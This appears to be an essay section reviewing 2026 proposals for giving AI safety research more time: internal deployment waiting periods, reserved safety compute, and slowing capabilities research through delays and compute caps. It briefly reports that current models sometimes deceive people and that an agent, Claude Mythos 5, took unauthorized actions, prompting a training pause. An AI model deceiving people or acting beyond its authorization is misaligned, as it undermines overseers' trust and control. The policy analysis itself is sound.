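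*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers register each checkpoint, a saved version of a model in training, with an auditor. For a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, they could use it internally only for safety testing. The longer periods would help testers find problems that appear only in long tasks or large groups of agents. But the rule would also stop safety teams from using the checkpoint to write code or design experiments, whereas Anthropic's wait, as Lotz describes it, restricts only capabilities research. The proposed rule would therefore give people more time for testing without shortening the differential lag.

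A head start that only employees get doesn't help safety researchers outside the companies. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* estimates from METR's chart of Anthropic's models that the company's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from late February to late September 2026. On the public version of the index, models that scored 5 points higher used to be able to complete tasks twice as long. If the two scales are comparable, outsiders were using models that could handle tasks only about half as long.

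Brinton would close this gap by allowing companies to use only publicly released models in their own research. Patel similarly proposes letting a company use a model to build its successor only after the model has been publicly available for at least 90 days. He thinks wide use would reveal alignment problems that a company might miss. Outside safety researchers would then get new models before capabilities researchers inside could use them. But everyone else would get them too, including people who want to use them for cyberattacks. Companies could reduce this risk by giving access only to approved safety researchers, but then the companies would decide who could study their models.

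Waiting periods are also hard to enforce, because a company could secretly use a new model on processors that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule that delays internal use requires outside auditors to check how a company uses its compute.

### Reserved compute

Early access does little for a safety team that has too few processors to run the model. In an estimate published in September 2026, Anthropic put safety work at about 6 percent of its research compute for the week of July 13 to 20, and research performed by AI at about 12 percent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements. One week may not be typical, and the result depends on how Anthropic defines safety work.

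Reserving a share of compute for safety would protect safety teams when other teams want more processors. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes reserving 25 percent once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and larger shares after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent figure is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs, so it isn't directly tied to how much alignment research is needed. ptd admits that the proposal is not enough. It would take effect 5 points below the level at which AI would outperform top experts according to the AI Futures Project's model, which could leave little time to use the extra compute.

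Suppose Anthropic raised the safety share of its research compute from 6 to 25 percent and everything else went to capabilities research. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes for capabilities research in his main example, capabilities research would slow by about 11 percent and safety research would become twice as fast. In the delay model with an 18-month safety lag, this would raise the safety work done in time from 6.5 years to about 17, even if the extra compute had no effect until the lag ended. But if safety researchers cannot check agents' work any faster, they may not be able to use four times as much compute.

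The compute could come from capabilities research or from customers, who would get less service, and Gan compares the two options. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time, but it makes customers wait longer for better models and prolongs the period in which people use dangerous models that nobody fully understands.

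In Gan's main scenario, a company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capabilities research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers. If it takes compute from customers and uses most of it for safety early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over the dangerous period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. These probabilities follow from Gan's assumptions and are not estimates of the real risk. Using the compute early would help less if agents could not yet do useful safety research.

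Gan finds that when capabilities research takes more than about 64 percent of a company's compute, the company gives up less by taking safety compute from that research than from customers, even if customers could later use all the compute the research frees. One leading company's accounts for 2026 show at least 73 percent of its compute spending on uses other than serving paying customers. That favors taking safety compute from capabilities research, though some of the 73 percent may go to other uses.

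No leading company appears to have committed a binding share of its compute to safety research. OpenAI did not keep its 2023 promise of 20 percent, and its current plan for an automated researcher has no such commitment. Companies have accepted large compute overheads for safety measures that they need right away. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute required (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). But monitoring current agents does not necessarily help researchers align future ones.

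Outside researchers are getting more compute too. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a five-year pledge averaging about $50 million a year. In February, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI noted that independent researchers often cannot do work that requires frontier models and a lot of compute. NVIDIA's pledge helps with compute but does not give researchers access to unreleased models.

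### Slowing capabilities research

The remaining option is to postpone dangerous capability so that a lag does less harm. In the delay model's main example, each extra month gives safety researchers ten more months of work if they can already use AI agents productively, and one if they can't. Slowing capabilities research is therefore worth more when people also shorten the safety lag.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. Current models can act as agents and sometimes deceive people, so he expects researchers to learn much more from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,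 Part 2* (2026), he still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks developers can build it safely.

Carlsmith also wants extra time, even if developers automate alignment research safely. He thinks developers could have AI systems as good as top human researchers and still fail because they did too little research before more dangerous systems arrived. He considers it extremely dangerous to rush this work while AI is rapidly improving itself.

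Companies have already slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026. In early September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and improve its alignment. Amodei said this delay was not a response to an incident. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the delay could last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

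Amodei considers a six-week delay a substantial setback because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares nevertheless rose on the news. A one-day rise in share price is weak evidence about how much a short delay harms a company, and it cannot show how investors would react to a year-long delay.

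If a company delays training a model, rather than delaying the use of a finished one, safety researchers gain time but have to spend it working with an older model. annawang also warns of an *overhang*. If researchers keep finding better algorithms while training is on hold, the next model may be a larger jump than usual and leave safety researchers less time to adapt. The overhang would be smaller if the company also limited capabilities experiments during the delay.

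The AI Futures Project proposes a limit of that kind in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors would check the figures, and the companies would then move processors from capabilities research to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In the delay model with an 18-month safety lag, one more year would raise the total from 6.5 years of safety work to 16.5. Larsen and Dean, however, think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use that year to set up a longer-lasting system of limits.

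The cap depends on distinguishing safety research from capabilities research, which is often difficult. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also makes models safer. This would make it harder for a company to relabel capabilities projects as safety research, but it would also restrict some useful alignment work. For example, a training method that makes models more honest about their mistakes might also make them better at research. If too much alignment work fell under the cap, the policy would slow both kinds of research and lose some of the advantage it was meant to give safety research.

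A company that slows down alone can postpone dangerous capability only until a competitor reaches it, so a year-long slowdown gains at most three months if the next company is three months behind. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government help where the law makes this difficult, and then to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of leading AI companies, including some of Amodei's competitors, have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In November 2026, Amodei was still proposing that future legislation address limits on the speed of this development.
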